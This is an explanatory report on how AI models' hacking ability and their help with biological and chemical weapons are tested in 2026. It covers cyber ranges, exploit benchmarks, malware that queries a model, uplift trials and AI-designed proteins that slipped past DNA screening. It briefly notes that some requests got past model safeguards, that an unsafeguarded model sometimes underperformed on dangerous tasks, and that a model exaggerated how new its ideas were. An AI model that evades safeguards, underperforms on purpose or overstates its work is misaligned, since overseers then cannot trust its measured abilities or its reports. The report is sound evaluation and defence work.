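By mid-2026, open-weight models were catching up with closed ones. AISI gave GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro 70 short hacking tasks, ranging in difficulty from those a person with some technical background could do to those for experts with at least ten years' experience. Each model had five attempts per task. GLM-5.2 did about as well as the best closed models from four months earlier, and V4-Pro matched a closed model from five months earlier. Counting the results from simulated networks as well, AISI estimated that open models trailed closed ones by four to seven months, down from six to ten months for open models released between January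 and September 2025. Safeguards hardly interfered with the tests. AISI didn't tune its setup to the open models, so it probably underestimated them slightly.

### The Kimi K3 assessment

Moonshot released Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026 and planned to publish the weights by 27 July. UK AISI and CAISI published *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) on 23 July. They ran only some of their tests because of how Moonshot hosted the model.

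The first test was ExploitBench, a public benchmark from Carnegie Mellon University. It gives a model 41 known flaws in the software that runs web code in the Chrome browser, and measures how far the model gets towards a working attack on each. Kimi K3 scored 32%, ahead of GLM-5.2 at 24%. *China's Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows* (Shen, 2026) reports that the leading American models, which the institutes didn't name, averaged 76.2%. The American models ran code of the attacker's choice, the most serious result, on an average of 20 of the 41 flaws, while Kimi K3 did so on none.

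The second test was a cyber range, a simulated corporate network. The attack had 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. Over ten attempts, Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and step 28.5 for the most capable American models. It completed the whole attack once, while the two best closed models had completed it in six and seven attempts out of ten. One success in ten is compatible with a true success rate from below 1% to about 45%, so the result shows that Kimi K3 can complete the attack but not how reliably. The network also had no active defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms.

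The institutes combined results into an overall score on which 400 extra points mean ten times the odds of solving a task. For a difference of $d$ points,

$$\text{odds ratio} = 10^{d/400}.$$

If a model has a 50% chance of completing a task, a model scoring 400 points higher would succeed about 91% of the time. Kimi K3's overall score is less certain than the others because it is based only on ExploitBench, while the other models' scores cover more tasks and more kinds of hacking.

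The institutes switched off the American models' system-level safeguards to measure their full ability, but the versions on public sale have those safeguards. Kimi K3's own safeguards didn't stop it from attempting the attacks. An ordinary criminal choosing between Kimi K3 and a protected American model might therefore find a much smaller difference than the institutes measured, or even prefer Kimi K3.

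The result was reassuring in July, but Moonshot released Kimi K3.1 Pro in October and its weights in November. AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) uses three new simulated networks with stronger security measures to compare it with an Anthropic model from June. The two performed about equally, and neither completed the hardest network. AISI concludes that open models still trail closed ones by roughly as long as before, but that the hacking ability available to anyone who downloads a model has increased.

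### Malware that calls a model

ARTEX keeps its AI on the attacker's side, but some malware contacts a model from the victim's computer. In July 2025 Ukraine's computer emergency response team, CERT-UA, reported an early example, a program called LAMEHUG that hackers had emailed to Ukrainian government bodies. It sent written instructions through the online service Hugging Face to a Qwen model, made by the Chinese company Alibaba. It then ran the commands the model returned, which collected information about the computer and searched for documents. CERT-UA attributed the attack with moderate confidence to APT28, a hacking group connected with Russian military intelligence.

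Some malware gets its commands from an AI model while it runs. A captured copy doesn't contain those commands, so a scanner that looks for known malicious commands may miss it. LAMEHUG's file did contain its instructions to the model, in plain language, so analysts could read what its makers wanted. To see what such a program would do, analysts have to run it in isolation, preferably several times, because the model may return different commands each time.

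Calling an outside model also creates a weakness for the attacker. The malware needs an internet connection and usually an account, so the AI provider can cut it off and the victim can notice the traffic. A connection to an AI service may look like ordinary work on an office computer, but it should stand out on a server that controls a water plant's pumps, provided somebody is monitoring the network. Attackers could avoid the connection by packing a small model into the malware, but the file would be much larger and the model less capable.

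## How AI's ability to carry out cyberattacks is tested

Captured attack tools show only what hackers have already built, so researchers also test what newer models could help them do. They give a model hacking tasks in a laboratory, ranging from short puzzles to attacks on whole simulated networks, and record how far it gets. They add harder tasks as models solve the existing ones.

### From puzzles to networks

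The simplest tests are capture-the-flag (CTF) challenges, which come from human hacking contests. Testers hide a piece of text, the flag, behind a weakness in a program or website, and the model passes if it finds the text. A computer can mark the answers, so a laboratory can run many attempts. According to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*, no model could complete an expert-level challenge before April 2025. A year later, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview succeeded 73% of the time.

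A capture-the-flag (CTF) challenge tests one skill in isolation, and its format reveals that there is something to find. *Cyber Range Design at UK AISI* (Ghanem, 2025) gives other reasons why the institute looked beyond these puzzles, including that they are limited in complexity and poorly represent defenders' monitoring.

Exploit benchmarks, such as the ExploitBench test that Kimi K3 took in July 2026, are closer to real attacks because they use known flaws in real software, but they quickly become less informative. OpenAI reports that its GPT-6 Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, compared with Kimi K3's 32%. But GPT-6 Astra scored only 39.0% on a version rebuilt with flaws from the previous three months, according to noze's *GPT-6 Astra*, an analysis of the model's launch results. The model may have seen descriptions of the older flaws in training, or the newer flaws may be harder to exploit.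 Either way, the 100% score overstates the model's ability to exploit newly disclosed flaws.

Cyber ranges are simulated networks that test whether a model can combine many skills into one attack. The model has to find its way around the network, break into one machine after another and recover from its own mistakes. Ranges take much longer to build than puzzles, so there are few of them, and a model's score depends heavily on the details of each one.

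### How a range run works

AISI tested Kimi K3 on The Last Ones, a 32-step cyber range that imitates a company network. The network has about 20 machines in four sections. Its designers built in a chain of weaknesses that an attacker can exploit to go from exploring the network to taking it over completely.

Testers first decide what access the model starts with. In The Last Ones, the model is already connected to the network, so the test doesn't show whether it could break in from outside. Starting access can greatly affect the result. The Next Web's *A cheap piece of software erased Booz Allen's own AI threat ranking* describes a test by the consultancy Booz Allen in which Claude Mythos, given a stolen employee login, took administrator control on every attempt. Mythos also succeeded on a harder version with no login, which every other model failed.

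The testers then give the model a goal and connect it to controlling software. This software affects the result, as it does in attackers' own tools. Claude Sonnet 5 came 15th of 18 in the Booz Allen test, but pairing it with cheap attack software changed the ranking. A low score may therefore mean only that the testers used poor software.

Each run also has a limit on tokens, the word fragments that a model reads and writes. AISI usually allows 100 million tokens because an agent rereads much of its earlier work every time it acts. The run ends when the model reaches the goal or the token limit.

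Testers can score a run by whether the model finished or by how many steps it completed. Counting steps lets testers compare models that never finish, but it doesn't show why a model stopped. AISI notes that a model may lack the hacking skill for the next step, or have the skill but be unable to sustain a long plan.

Finally, the testers repeat the run, usually ten times at AISI, because a model can do well on one run and badly on the next. *AgentCyberRange* (2026), which introduced an openly available set of ranges, found high variation between runs.

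### Seven models on two ranges

In *Measuring AI Agents' Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios*, AISI compared seven models released between August 2024 and February 2026. It tested them on The Last Ones and on Cooling Tower, a range involving a seven-step attack on an industrial control system.

On the company network, newer models completed more steps with the same number of tokens. With 10 million tokens, OpenAI's GPT-4o (August 2024) completed 1.7 steps on average, and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) completed 9.8.

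Spending more tokens also helped. Raising the budget from 10 million to 100 million tokens increased the number of steps by up to 59%, with no sign of levelling off. AISI describes the relationship as log-linear, which means that each tenfold increase in tokens adds about the same number of steps:

$$\text{steps} \approx a + b \log_{10}(\text{tokens}),$$

where $a$ and $b$ differ between models. For Opus 4.6, $b$ is about 6, since it averaged 16 steps with 100 million tokens. An attacker needs no skill to buy this improvement, only money. But the improvement gets expensive quickly. If the line continued, Opus 4.6 would need several hundred times as many tokens to average all 32 steps, which would cost tens of thousands of dollars per run at the price AISI gives. Waiting a few months for a better model turned out to be far cheaper.

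The best single run in the study completed 22 of the 32 steps, or more than two-thirds. AISI estimated that those steps would take a human expert about six of the 14 hours needed for the whole range. The later steps are evidently slower, so a step count overstates the progress of a model that stops partway. The human times are also rough, as AISI later raised its estimate for the whole range to 20 hours.

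Progress on the industrial range was much slower. The most recent models completed an average of between 1.2 and 1.4 of the seven steps, and no run got past the third.

### Claude Mythos Preview

In April 2026, AISI reported that Claude Mythos Preview had become the first model to finish The Last Ones. It succeeded in three of ten attempts and completed an average of 22 steps per attempt, as many as the best run in the earlier study.

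Mythos Preview failed to complete the Cooling Tower range. This may be weak evidence about its ability to attack industrial equipment, because the model got stuck in the part that simulates ordinary IT. The same obstacle would protect a water utility whose pump controllers can be reached only through its office network, but not one whose controllers are directly on the internet.

Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* reports that in later tests Mythos Preview finished Cooling Tower in three of ten attempts and The Last Ones in six of ten. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 finished The Last Ones in three of ten. The improvement from three to six on The Last Ones could be chance, since with ten runs the 95% confidence intervals are about 7 to 65% and 26 to 88%. The Cooling Tower result is more informative because no model had finished that range before.

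By the summer, two of the best models, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Mythos 5, could nearly complete the full simulation in The Last Ones, according to The Decoder. AISI had already warned in April that ranges without defences would soon be so easy that they could not distinguish between the best models, and it was building harder ones.

### Zero Energy

The hardest of these, Zero Energy, simulates a fictional company doing sensitive commercial research. AISI spent five months designing, building and securing it with the security firm SpecterOps, and the NCSC helped review the design. The company's network has separate Windows systems for corporate work, management and research, and its protections include security software on the machines and a dedicated computer for administrators. Unlike The Last Ones, which certainly has a solution, Zero Energy was built without a planted route through the network,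 so the model has to discover whether one exists.

In the tests described in *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026), each model started on a computer that could reach the network but had no login to the company's systems. The testers told it to gain administrative control of the research systems and gave it no further directions.

AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) announced the results on 1 December:

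| Model | Runs solved | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |

The fastest run by GPT-6.2 Astra took 5 hours 18 minutes and cost about $50. That run made the headlines, but the median is a better guide. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) also points out that AISI's staff spent five months building the network, and that some of the coverage mistakenly compared this with the five hours the model took to break into it. Nobody has reported how long a human team would take to break in.

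AISI found the models' methods as striking as their success. The models formed hypotheses about the protected services, designed experiments to test them, and built or repaired their own tools. AISI had seen none of this behaviour in its earlier ranges. *GPT-6.2 Astra 'blew through' the UK's hardest cyber test in five hours* (Ana Maria Constantin, 2026) quotes a post by AISI's chief executive, Henry de Zoete: "We expected this range to hold for a lot longer."

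The contrast with GPT-5.6 Sol also shows why testers use ranges. In *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, an evaluation by the security company Irregular, GPT-6 Astra scored 100% on short network-attack tasks and GPT-5.6 Sol scored 94%. The gap between the two models on Zero Energy was larger than those scores would have led readers to expect. Sol failed to solve Zero Energy, but according to Thesis9 it might have succeeded with more time, more tokens or different prompts.

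### What 12 successes in 12 prove

A model that succeeds 12 times in 12 doesn't necessarily succeed every time. Suppose its true success rate on Zero Energy is $p$ and the runs are independent. The chance of 12 successes in a row is then $p^{12}$. To find the lowest success rate that is reasonably compatible with the result, set this chance to 5%:

$$p^{12} = 0.05, \qquad p = 0.05^{1/12} \approx 0.78.$$

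The one-sided 95% lower bound is therefore about 78%. For GPT-6 Astra's 11 successes, the same calculation gives 76%. An infrastructure fault cut short a twelfth run, and counting that run as a failure would lower the bound to about 66%. Counting it would be too harsh because the fault was unrelated to the model.

The bound applies only to this network as it was set up. Repeating a run reduces the uncertainty from chance variation in the model's performance, but every run uses the same network, including the mistakes made in building it. Twelve runs on one network are much weaker evidence about companies in general than one run on each of 12 networks.

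One of those mistakes, an error in a router's set-up, was serious because it let the models reach protected internal services without first breaking into the machines that face the outside world. The models still had no login, but AISI says they effectively started from a position of assumed compromise, as if an attacker already had a foothold. The result is therefore good evidence of how well the models can move through a network and take control of it, but poor evidence of whether they can get in. Attackers do often get a foothold without breaking into outward-facing machines, for example by tricking an employee. In the next version, AISI plans to test the models separately with and without a foothold.

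As in the Kimi K3 assessment, AISI ran the models without the safeguards that restrict the public versions. Ordinary users would face those safeguards, but someone who stole a model's weights might not. When OpenAI tested attempts to get round the safeguards, Astra refused 91.5% of requests for forbidden hacking help, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Roughly one request in 12 still got through Astra's safeguards, and a long intrusion needs many such requests. OpenAI also monitors accounts it considers high-risk, which should make repeated attempts harder.

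Zero Energy had automated security software, but no human or AI defenders watched the alerts or responded to intrusions. A 15-hour run would give a competent security team plenty of time to notice something. Models may also have improved least at avoiding detection. GPT-6 Astra scored 52% on Irregular's evasion tasks, practically the same as GPT-5.6 Sol's 51%, and *AgentCyberRange* found in June that models left warning signals when they faced defences. According to *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026), the NCSC took a similar view in March. These findings suggest that active defenders would have caught some of the runs, but AISI's test can't show how many. A small water utility may have nobody watching at night, though, so the lack of defenders is realistic for some targets.

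Other features made the network easier to attack. It lacked security updates from September onwards, and AISI had turned off some Windows features that isolate stored login secrets, because they didn't work well in the simulation. The network was small, with no cloud services, real users or forgotten old systems, so there were fewer ways in but also less to search. Internet access was off, so the models couldn't look up information that a real attacker could. AISI calls the result "a floor, not a ceiling", since better controlling software, a larger budget or a human partner could all improve performance. AISI didn't measure uplift, which is how much either model would help a person.

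OpenAI gives its highest rating, "Critical", to a model that can develop working attacks on previously unknown flaws in many hardened real-world critical systems, or that can devise and carry out a new attack on hardened targets from start to finish when given only a general goal. AISI says its results support that rating for both Astra models. Irregular, however, found that GPT-6 Astra's abilities "did not extend to successful attacks against fully hardened targets". The two findings are compatible if Zero Energy counts as hardened but not *fully* hardened. That seems a fair description, since the network had good protections but some were switched off and nobody was defending it.

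### Tests aimed at industrial systems

Zero Energy tests attacks on office IT and does not include a power station, despite its name. Researchers studying attacks on pumps and turbines need other evidence, and there is much less of it.

*AI is getting better at hacking power and water systems* (Sabin, 2026) reports a study by the security company Frenos. The researchers gave ten AI models information about potential industrial targets and asked them to work out the steps needed to achieve specific objectives. In 2,520 of the nearly 17,000 tests, the models tried to construct a complete attack plan.

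Three models produced a successful plan in roughly 90% of attempts. Three others that the researchers considered frontier models did so in only 17.9% to 31.9%. The best foreign open-weight model reached 36.2%, and the best American one reached 5.2%. Frenos didn't name any of the models, so outsiders can't repeat the comparison, check whether the best three are sold to the public, or explain why models of supposedly similar standing differ so much.

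The larger limitation is that the models didn't carry out these plans. A plan that looks complete may still fail at an unexpected password prompt. Frenos also supplied information that a real attacker would have to gather. Its figures therefore can't be compared with the 30% success rate on Cooling Tower, where the model had to make every step work. As a security company, Frenos also has a commercial interest in alarming results. However, it used fairly simple controlling software, and co-founder Harry Thomas says better software might have improved the scores.

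Even so, planning ability deserves attention in OT. An intruder who reaches a water plant's control network may not know which controller runs which pump, and working that out used to require an engineer. Sabin also notes that industrial systems can react badly to unexpected traffic, so even a failed attack could disrupt a service. A range that counts only completed attacks would miss that disruption.

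Anthropic's *Experimenting with AI to defend critical infrastructure* describes an exercise in which a model carried out attacks on a simulated water treatment plant. Pacific Northwest National Laboratory (PNNL), an American government laboratory, runs the simulation for CISA, combining computers with a model of the physical process. In summer 2025, PNNL's researchers used Claude Sonnet 4 to re-create attacks so that defenders could study them, change the defences and run the attacks again. PNNL estimates that re-creating the attacks took three hours instead of several weeks.

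Claude saved an impressive amount of time, but the people it helped were experts. They built the software that controlled Claude and supplied ready-made tools for some of the steps, and the three hours apparently don't include this preparation. Anthropic doesn't report how many runs PNNL made or how often they succeeded, but it does report that when one of the supplied tools failed, Claude found and used another known technique that did the same job. This is useful evidence that Claude can adapt, though one incident isn't enough to tell how often it would recover. The model was also well behind the most capable models by the end of 2026, so the exercise probably understates what a current model could do with the same tools.

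Of these studies, Cooling Tower gives the best evidence of what a model can do by itself in an industrial setting. But it is a single range of seven steps, so there is still very little evidence for judging the risk to a particular water plant.

### A jump or a trend?

Officials and the AI industry disagree about whether models' hacking ability jumped suddenly in 2026. Meserole (2026), in *The AI Security Landscape*, told a US House subcommittee in June that the latest models followed a longstanding trend. He heads the Frontier Model Forum, which represents six companies including OpenAI and Anthropic. The NCSC took the other side in *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026), published the same day as AISI's Zero Energy results.

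Meserole's main example is SWE-bench Verified, a test of software engineering. In early 2025, researchers predicted that the best score would rise from about 60% to 87% by early 2026. The leading models scored around 80% at the start of 2026, and Mythos then scored 93%, only slightly above the forecast. But SWE-bench doesn't test hacking, and because scores can't exceed 100%, a large improvement can look small. A model that scores 93% fails 7% of tasks, about a third as many as a model that scores 80%.

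He also cites more relevant evidence, the growing number of unknown flaws that AI has found in real software. It found one in a 2024 contest, then 15 in one 2025 project and about 20 in another. However, different teams searched different programs with different amounts of effort, so these numbers are weak evidence of a trend.

AISI has measured hacking ability more directly, by the length of the tasks that models can complete, in terms of how long they would take a person. According to AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, the institute estimated in November 2025 that this length was doubling every eight months. By February 2026 its estimate was 4.7 months. If the length doubles every $T$ months, it grows in a year by a factor of

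$$2^{12/T},$$

which is 2.8 for the first estimate and 5.9 for the second. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then substantially exceeded both trends. So Meserole's claim that hacking ability stayed on trend is hard to reconcile with AISI's figures. AISI itself said it was unclear whether the two models marked a new, faster trend.

The range results look even more like a jump, partly because a model must get through every step to finish a range. If a model has the same chance $q$ of getting through each of 32 steps, its chance of finishing is $q^{32}$, which is 3% when $q$ is 90% and 52% when $q$ is 98%. A modest improvement at each step can therefore turn a range that a model almost never finishes into one that it finishes half the time. This makes the first completion of The Last Ones weak evidence of a sudden leap in ability.

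The average number of steps is less sensitive to this effect and also rose quickly. With 100 million tokens, the best model averaged 16 steps in February 2026 and 22 in April, and the most capable American models averaged 28.5 in July. At the smaller budget, adding about eight steps had taken 18 months. The steps vary in difficulty, but the later ones seem to take people longer, which makes the acceleration more impressive.

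The Zero Energy results add to the case for a leap in ability because the models did a kind of research that AISI hadn't seen before. Meserole testified six months before these results, so they don't show that he was wrong about the models he was describing. They also don't establish a trend, because AISI reported results for only three models, all from OpenAI, and can't say precisely how much harder Zero Energy is than its earlier ranges.

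On balance, AI's hacking ability grew faster in 2026 than AISI had forecast, and the NCSC has good reason to treat the change as important. Results from later models will show whether it was a single leap or the start of a steeper trend, and AISI plans to test other companies' models on the Zero Energy range. But GPT-6.2 Astra solved that range in all 12 of its runs, so a better model could do little more than solve it faster or at lower cost. AISI will need a harder range to measure further improvement.

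## How AI's help with biological and chemical weapons is tested

Evaluators can't let volunteers try to make a biological or chemical weapon, and they have no simulator for the whole process, as they do for attacks on company networks. They therefore test separate parts of the work, or harmless tasks that need similar skills. Their methods range from exam questions to eight weeks in a real laboratory. The results depend heavily on the method, and models have looked much more helpful in written tests than in laboratory work.

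### Harmless substitutes

A good substitute task needs the same skills as the dangerous one and has a result that evaluators can measure. When OpenAI tested whether a model could improve laboratory technique, it chose a standard reaction for joining pieces of DNA, partly because scientists control all the ingredients and can easily tell how well the reaction worked.

Other substitute tasks are defensive. Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Mythos 5.1, from September 2026, describes an exercise in which five PhD-level biologists, working with specialists in using AI, had 16 hours to devise new ways of resisting engineered pathogens. This takes some of the same creativity as designing a pathogen.

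Substitutes also leave out some of the difficulty. A student practising a harmless procedure can order materials openly and ask a supplier for advice, while a terrorist has to avoid attention.

Evaluators keep many of their tasks secret. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, which covers models released up to October 2025, leaves out the details of high-risk tasks to prevent misuse. A list of the hardest steps in making a weapon, with marked answers, would help somebody trying to make one. Publication could also spoil the test, because the questions might end up in the training data of later models. But secrecy means that an outsider who reads that a model beat the experts can't judge whether the questions were the important ones.

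Safeguards also complicate the measurements, because a model that refuses a question may still be able to answer it. Anthropic therefore ran several of its tests on an earlier version of Mythos 5.1 without refusal training. Even that version occasionally refused or underperformed on dangerous biology tasks. Anthropic doesn't think this affected its conclusions, but some scores may be slightly too low as a result.

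### Questions and written plans

The cheapest test is a set of questions written by experts. For *LABBench2* (2026), a collection of biology tests, experts took a working laboratory procedure, inserted an error that would clearly ruin the result, and described the failed experiment. The AI model had to find the error.

AISI tests models on more than 280 open-ended questions in each of biology and chemistry. People with PhDs or similar experience scored 38% on the biology questions, and by 2025 the best models scored up to 60% higher than that, or about 61%. Models did even better at troubleshooting (working out why an experiment failed). Experts scored 44% on biology troubleshooting, and the best models scored almost 90% higher than that. In mid-2025, models also began to beat experts on questions that included photographs like those a confused beginner might take.

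These impressive scores are for questions written by experts, whereas a beginner may not know which question to ask, or may leave out the detail that matters. A model can also answer many short questions correctly and still fail to combine the answers. AISI found that models could look up the DNA sequences for a design but struggled to complete it, for example because they joined the sequences in the wrong order.

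Evaluators therefore also ask for longer answers. AISI has models write complete laboratory procedures and scores each on a ten-point scale. A score below five means the procedure lacks at least one essential part. Models first wrote feasible procedures in late 2024. AISI confirmed some of them in a laboratory, which supports the scale but doesn't show how often a typical answer would work.

Other AI models mark the answers, because experts are slow and expensive. Persaud, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Grading for Efficiently Evaluating the Dual-Use Biological Capabilities*, tested an automatic marker at the research organisation RAND and concluded that its accuracy needed more rigorous study. One difficulty was that an answer with all the right steps in the wrong order could satisfy a checklist and still fail in the laboratory.

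The newest tests of this kind give an AI agent tasks that require both biology and programming. On *ABC-Bench* (2026), the leading models match or exceed human experts. The benchmark's developers also had o4-mini, an OpenAI model from April 2025, write instructions for a laboratory robot. The robot then joined pieces of DNA, doing the manual work that normally requires practised hands.

### How small trials miss real effects

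A high test score doesn't prove that a model would make a person more capable, so researchers run uplift trials. They randomly assign people to work with or without AI and compare the two groups' success rates. A reliable estimate of the difference requires many participants.

Suppose that 10% of novices can complete a task with the internet alone, and 20% can when they also have a model. The true uplift is 10 percentage points, and the model has doubled the success rate. If a company runs a trial with ten people in each group, it should expect one success without AI and two with it, but there is a 38% chance that the AI group will do no better than the group without AI. Even four successes against none would not be statistically significant by the usual standard. The company would need about 200 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the effect.

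Some real trials have been about as small as the invented one. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Human uplift trials* (July 2025) compared seven AI companies and listed a trial for only one, Anthropic. Groups of eight to ten people had up to two days to write a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. One group had only the internet, while the other also had a version of Claude without safeguards. The consultancy Deloitte graded the plans. A trial of that size can detect only a very large effect, so a result of "no significant difference" would have given little reassurance.

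A trial's comparison group matters as much as its size. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (November 2026), from the AI developer Reflection, describes a small trial in which novices planned a hypothetical biological task. Reflection compared its model, Beam, with Kimi K3, the Chinese model that AISI and CAISI had tested for hacking. Outside experts helped draw up a list of 14 things a workable plan should contain.

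Comparing Beam with a rival model makes sense for a company deciding whether to release a model, because attackers already have the rival. But if both models helped novices a lot, the trial would find little difference between them. The trial therefore measures only how much Beam adds to what people can get elsewhere, and can't show that Beam is harmless. Reflection acknowledges that the results aren't statistically significant and that nobody tried the plans in a laboratory.

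Two other studies found clear effects in written and computer-based work. In AISI's study, people without a scientific background wrote procedures for a demanding virology task. The odds of writing a feasible procedure were 4.7 times as high for those with frontier models as for those with only the internet (confidence interval 2.8 to 7.9).

The same odds ratio can mean a small or a large uplift, depending on how often the internet group succeeded. If 1% of that group had succeeded, 4.7 times the odds would mean a success rate of about 4.5% with AI, an uplift of 3.5 percentage points. If 10% had succeeded, the rate with AI would be about 34%, an uplift of 24 points.

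In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave novices eight sets of biology problems to solve on a computer, with up to 13 hours for the longest. Novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet (95% confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87), and they beat experts on three of the four sets with expert scores. But they did worse than the models alone, so the novices weren't getting the most out of them. The study came out in February, so its models were at least ten months old by December.

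The blog post *Novice Uplift?* (2026) objects that the headline figure of 4.16 hides low success rates of about 5% without AI and 17% with it. AI therefore adds 12 percentage points but still leaves 83% of the answers wrong. (Dividing 17 by 5 gives only 3.4, so the 4.16 presumably comes from a statistical adjustment.) The objection is fair, but if very few people can do something dangerous, a fourfold increase in their number is important even when most people still fail.

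### A laboratory trial with 153 novices

The best public evidence about practical laboratory work comes from a trial that the research organisation Active Site ran in Cambridge, Massachusetts, in the summer of 2025. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes the trial, which recruited 153 people with little laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates. The participants worked alone for eight weeks on five tasks that used harmless materials and together resembled the work of producing a virus from its genetic sequence.

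The researchers randomly assigned 77 people to use AI models and the internet, and 76 to use the internet alone. The models came from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, and had their safety filters switched off. Nobody taught the participants how to do the tasks. They had a goal, an equipped laboratory and a list of supplies that included things they didn't need. The staff who assessed their samples didn't know who had used AI.

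Four people with AI (5.2%) completed the three core tasks, compared with five people without it (6.6%). The measured uplift was −1.4 percentage points, which chance could easily explain, with a rough 95% confidence interval of −10 to +7 points. The researchers designed the trial to detect an uplift of 22 points, and it is good evidence against an uplift of that size, but AI could still have doubled the success rate.

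The trial was less informative than planned because the tasks were too hard. Experts and experienced forecasters had predicted that 12% would succeed without AI and 27% with it. So few succeeded in either group that the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

Some results suggested that AI helped with parts of the work. In the cell-growing task, 69% of the AI group succeeded, compared with 55% of the others, and they finished about six days sooner. That difference narrowly missed statistical significance, although it was significant among people who attended nearly every session. The AI group was also ahead at 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked. When the researchers pooled all the tasks, they estimated that AI multiplied the success rate on a typical task by 1.4, with a plausible range of 0.74 to 2.62. They chose this analysis after seeing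 the results, so it deserves less weight than the main comparison.

Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model, which is plausible for skills that are easier to learn by watching than by reading. People who used AI more were no more likely to succeed at growing cells. In AISI's own laboratory studies, however, novices who interacted more with the model did better, though AISI published no figures for these studies. An earlier pilot at Los Alamos National Laboratory, reported in *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025), compared ChatGPT o1 plus the internet with the internet alone, but had too few participants for a statistically significant result.

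Models that beat experts on exams were little help to beginners. Hong and colleagues suggest this was because novices couldn't recognise bad answers or ask good questions. Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026), in *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, read the participants' conversations with the models and found that the models often gave incorrect advice, which is a simpler explanation for part of the failure.

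In their clearest example, participants had to choose pieces of DNA from a collection and join them. In the original analysis, 56 people in the AI group counted as having chosen correctly, but many of them had requested several pieces, of which only some were right. According to the participants' notebooks, 29 people used the right pieces and the right method in their last attempt. Only 12 completed the task, so the success rate for the hands-on work could have been as high as 12 in 29 (41%), rather than the 12 in 56 (21%) that made this work look like the main obstacle.

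The 41% is an upper estimate, since the people who chose correctly may also have done the hands-on work more carefully, and it applies to only one of the three core tasks. But choosing the pieces is purely a computer problem, and Rodriguez and colleagues found that 2026 models no longer make several of the mistakes that misled participants and handle badly worded questions better. Repeating the trial could well show more uplift.

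Repeating the trial would take time. One of its researchers, in a post for METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, put the cost at $1.9 million and noted that companies released four new frontier models while the trial was running. He considers finding skilled staff harder than finding the money, and suggests running about two such trials a year to check whether the cheaper tests are still a good guide.

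### Help for trained scientists

Users with some scientific training may be more worrying than novices. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review from September, argues that people with basic university training in biology may benefit more from AI because they can ask precise questions and judge the answers. Real misuse may also differ from the trials. Gounder (2026), in *Anthropic report*, discusses five cases in which Anthropic stopped scientists from using Claude for research that could have supported weapons development.

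Anthropic's first threshold, CB-1, applies to a model that could significantly help people with basic technical training to make and use known chemical or biological weapons capable of catastrophic harm. Anthropic says it is hard to be sure whether Mythos 5.1 crosses this threshold, but applies the corresponding safeguards anyway. The second threshold, CB-2, applies to a model that could replace the rare experts whom a well-funded team would otherwise have to recruit to make new weapons. Anthropic decided that Mythos 5.1 did not reach CB-2 because its original ideas were weak, its strategic judgement was poor and it tended to make mistakes that only an expert would catch.

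The company's tests of Mythos 5.2 in November had similar results. *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes the company's account of an exercise in which expert teams worked with the model for up to 16 hours on harmless scientific problems. Graders estimated that the teams' reports would have taken 15 working days to reproduce without the model, compared with 8.4 for reports made with an earlier model, Opus 5.5. Yet no report scored above three out of ten for feasibility, and the model tended to exaggerate how new its ideas were.

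This suggests that the model saves experts a lot of reading and analysis time without yet replacing their judgement. But the time saved is the graders' estimate, which would be more convincing if another group had done the same work without AI. Mowshowitz agrees that Mythos 5.2 falls short of CB-2 but complains that Anthropic hasn't said what score would have changed its mind. In a review of the Mythos 5.1 decision, MCNAIR urged the company to run more tests with people and to seek independent risk assessments. Both criticisms are reasonable, because a threshold without a number leaves the decision to the developer's judgement.

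### Design models and DNA orders

Some AI models produce designs rather than advice. A scientist might use one to predict a protein's shape or propose a new protein for a medicine. Exam questions can't test these specialised models, so evaluators compare the models' predictions with laboratory measurements, preferably of harmless molecules. The chemistry and biology team at CAISSI (formerly CAISI) lists evaluating such prediction and design among its tasks.

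Specialised biological tools have usually required expertise to operate, which limits who can misuse them, but general-purpose agents may reduce that barrier. Lee, Worland and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLM Agents Select and Engage with Biological Tools?*, found that agents could handle the first interactions with such tools. This falls some way short of producing a working design, and the researchers recommend testing design ability directly.

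Many scientists order DNA from companies, which can help prevent dangerous designs from being made by comparing orders with known sequences of concern. In a study led by Microsoft researchers and published in *Science* in October 2025, Bruce Wittmann, Eric Horvitz and colleagues tested whether AI-designed proteins could get past this screening. Working entirely on computers, they used AI to generate more than 70,000 altered versions of 72 harmful proteins and ran them through four screening programs. The programs missed many of the altered versions, and some programs missed far more than others.

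The researchers told the screening companies and the authorities before publishing, and worked with the companies to fix their programs. The updated programs caught on average about 97% of the versions that seemed most likely to keep their harmful function, a large improvement. The researchers made none of the proteins, so it is unclear how many would have worked. Better software also doesn't help if a company doesn't screen its orders.

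The researchers found the weakness in the screening, repaired it and tested again, much as a security firm tests a network. They also restricted access to the most sensitive data and methods, though approved scientists can apply to see them. Protein-design models will improve, so the screening companies will need to repeat the test.

### Why chemistry is different

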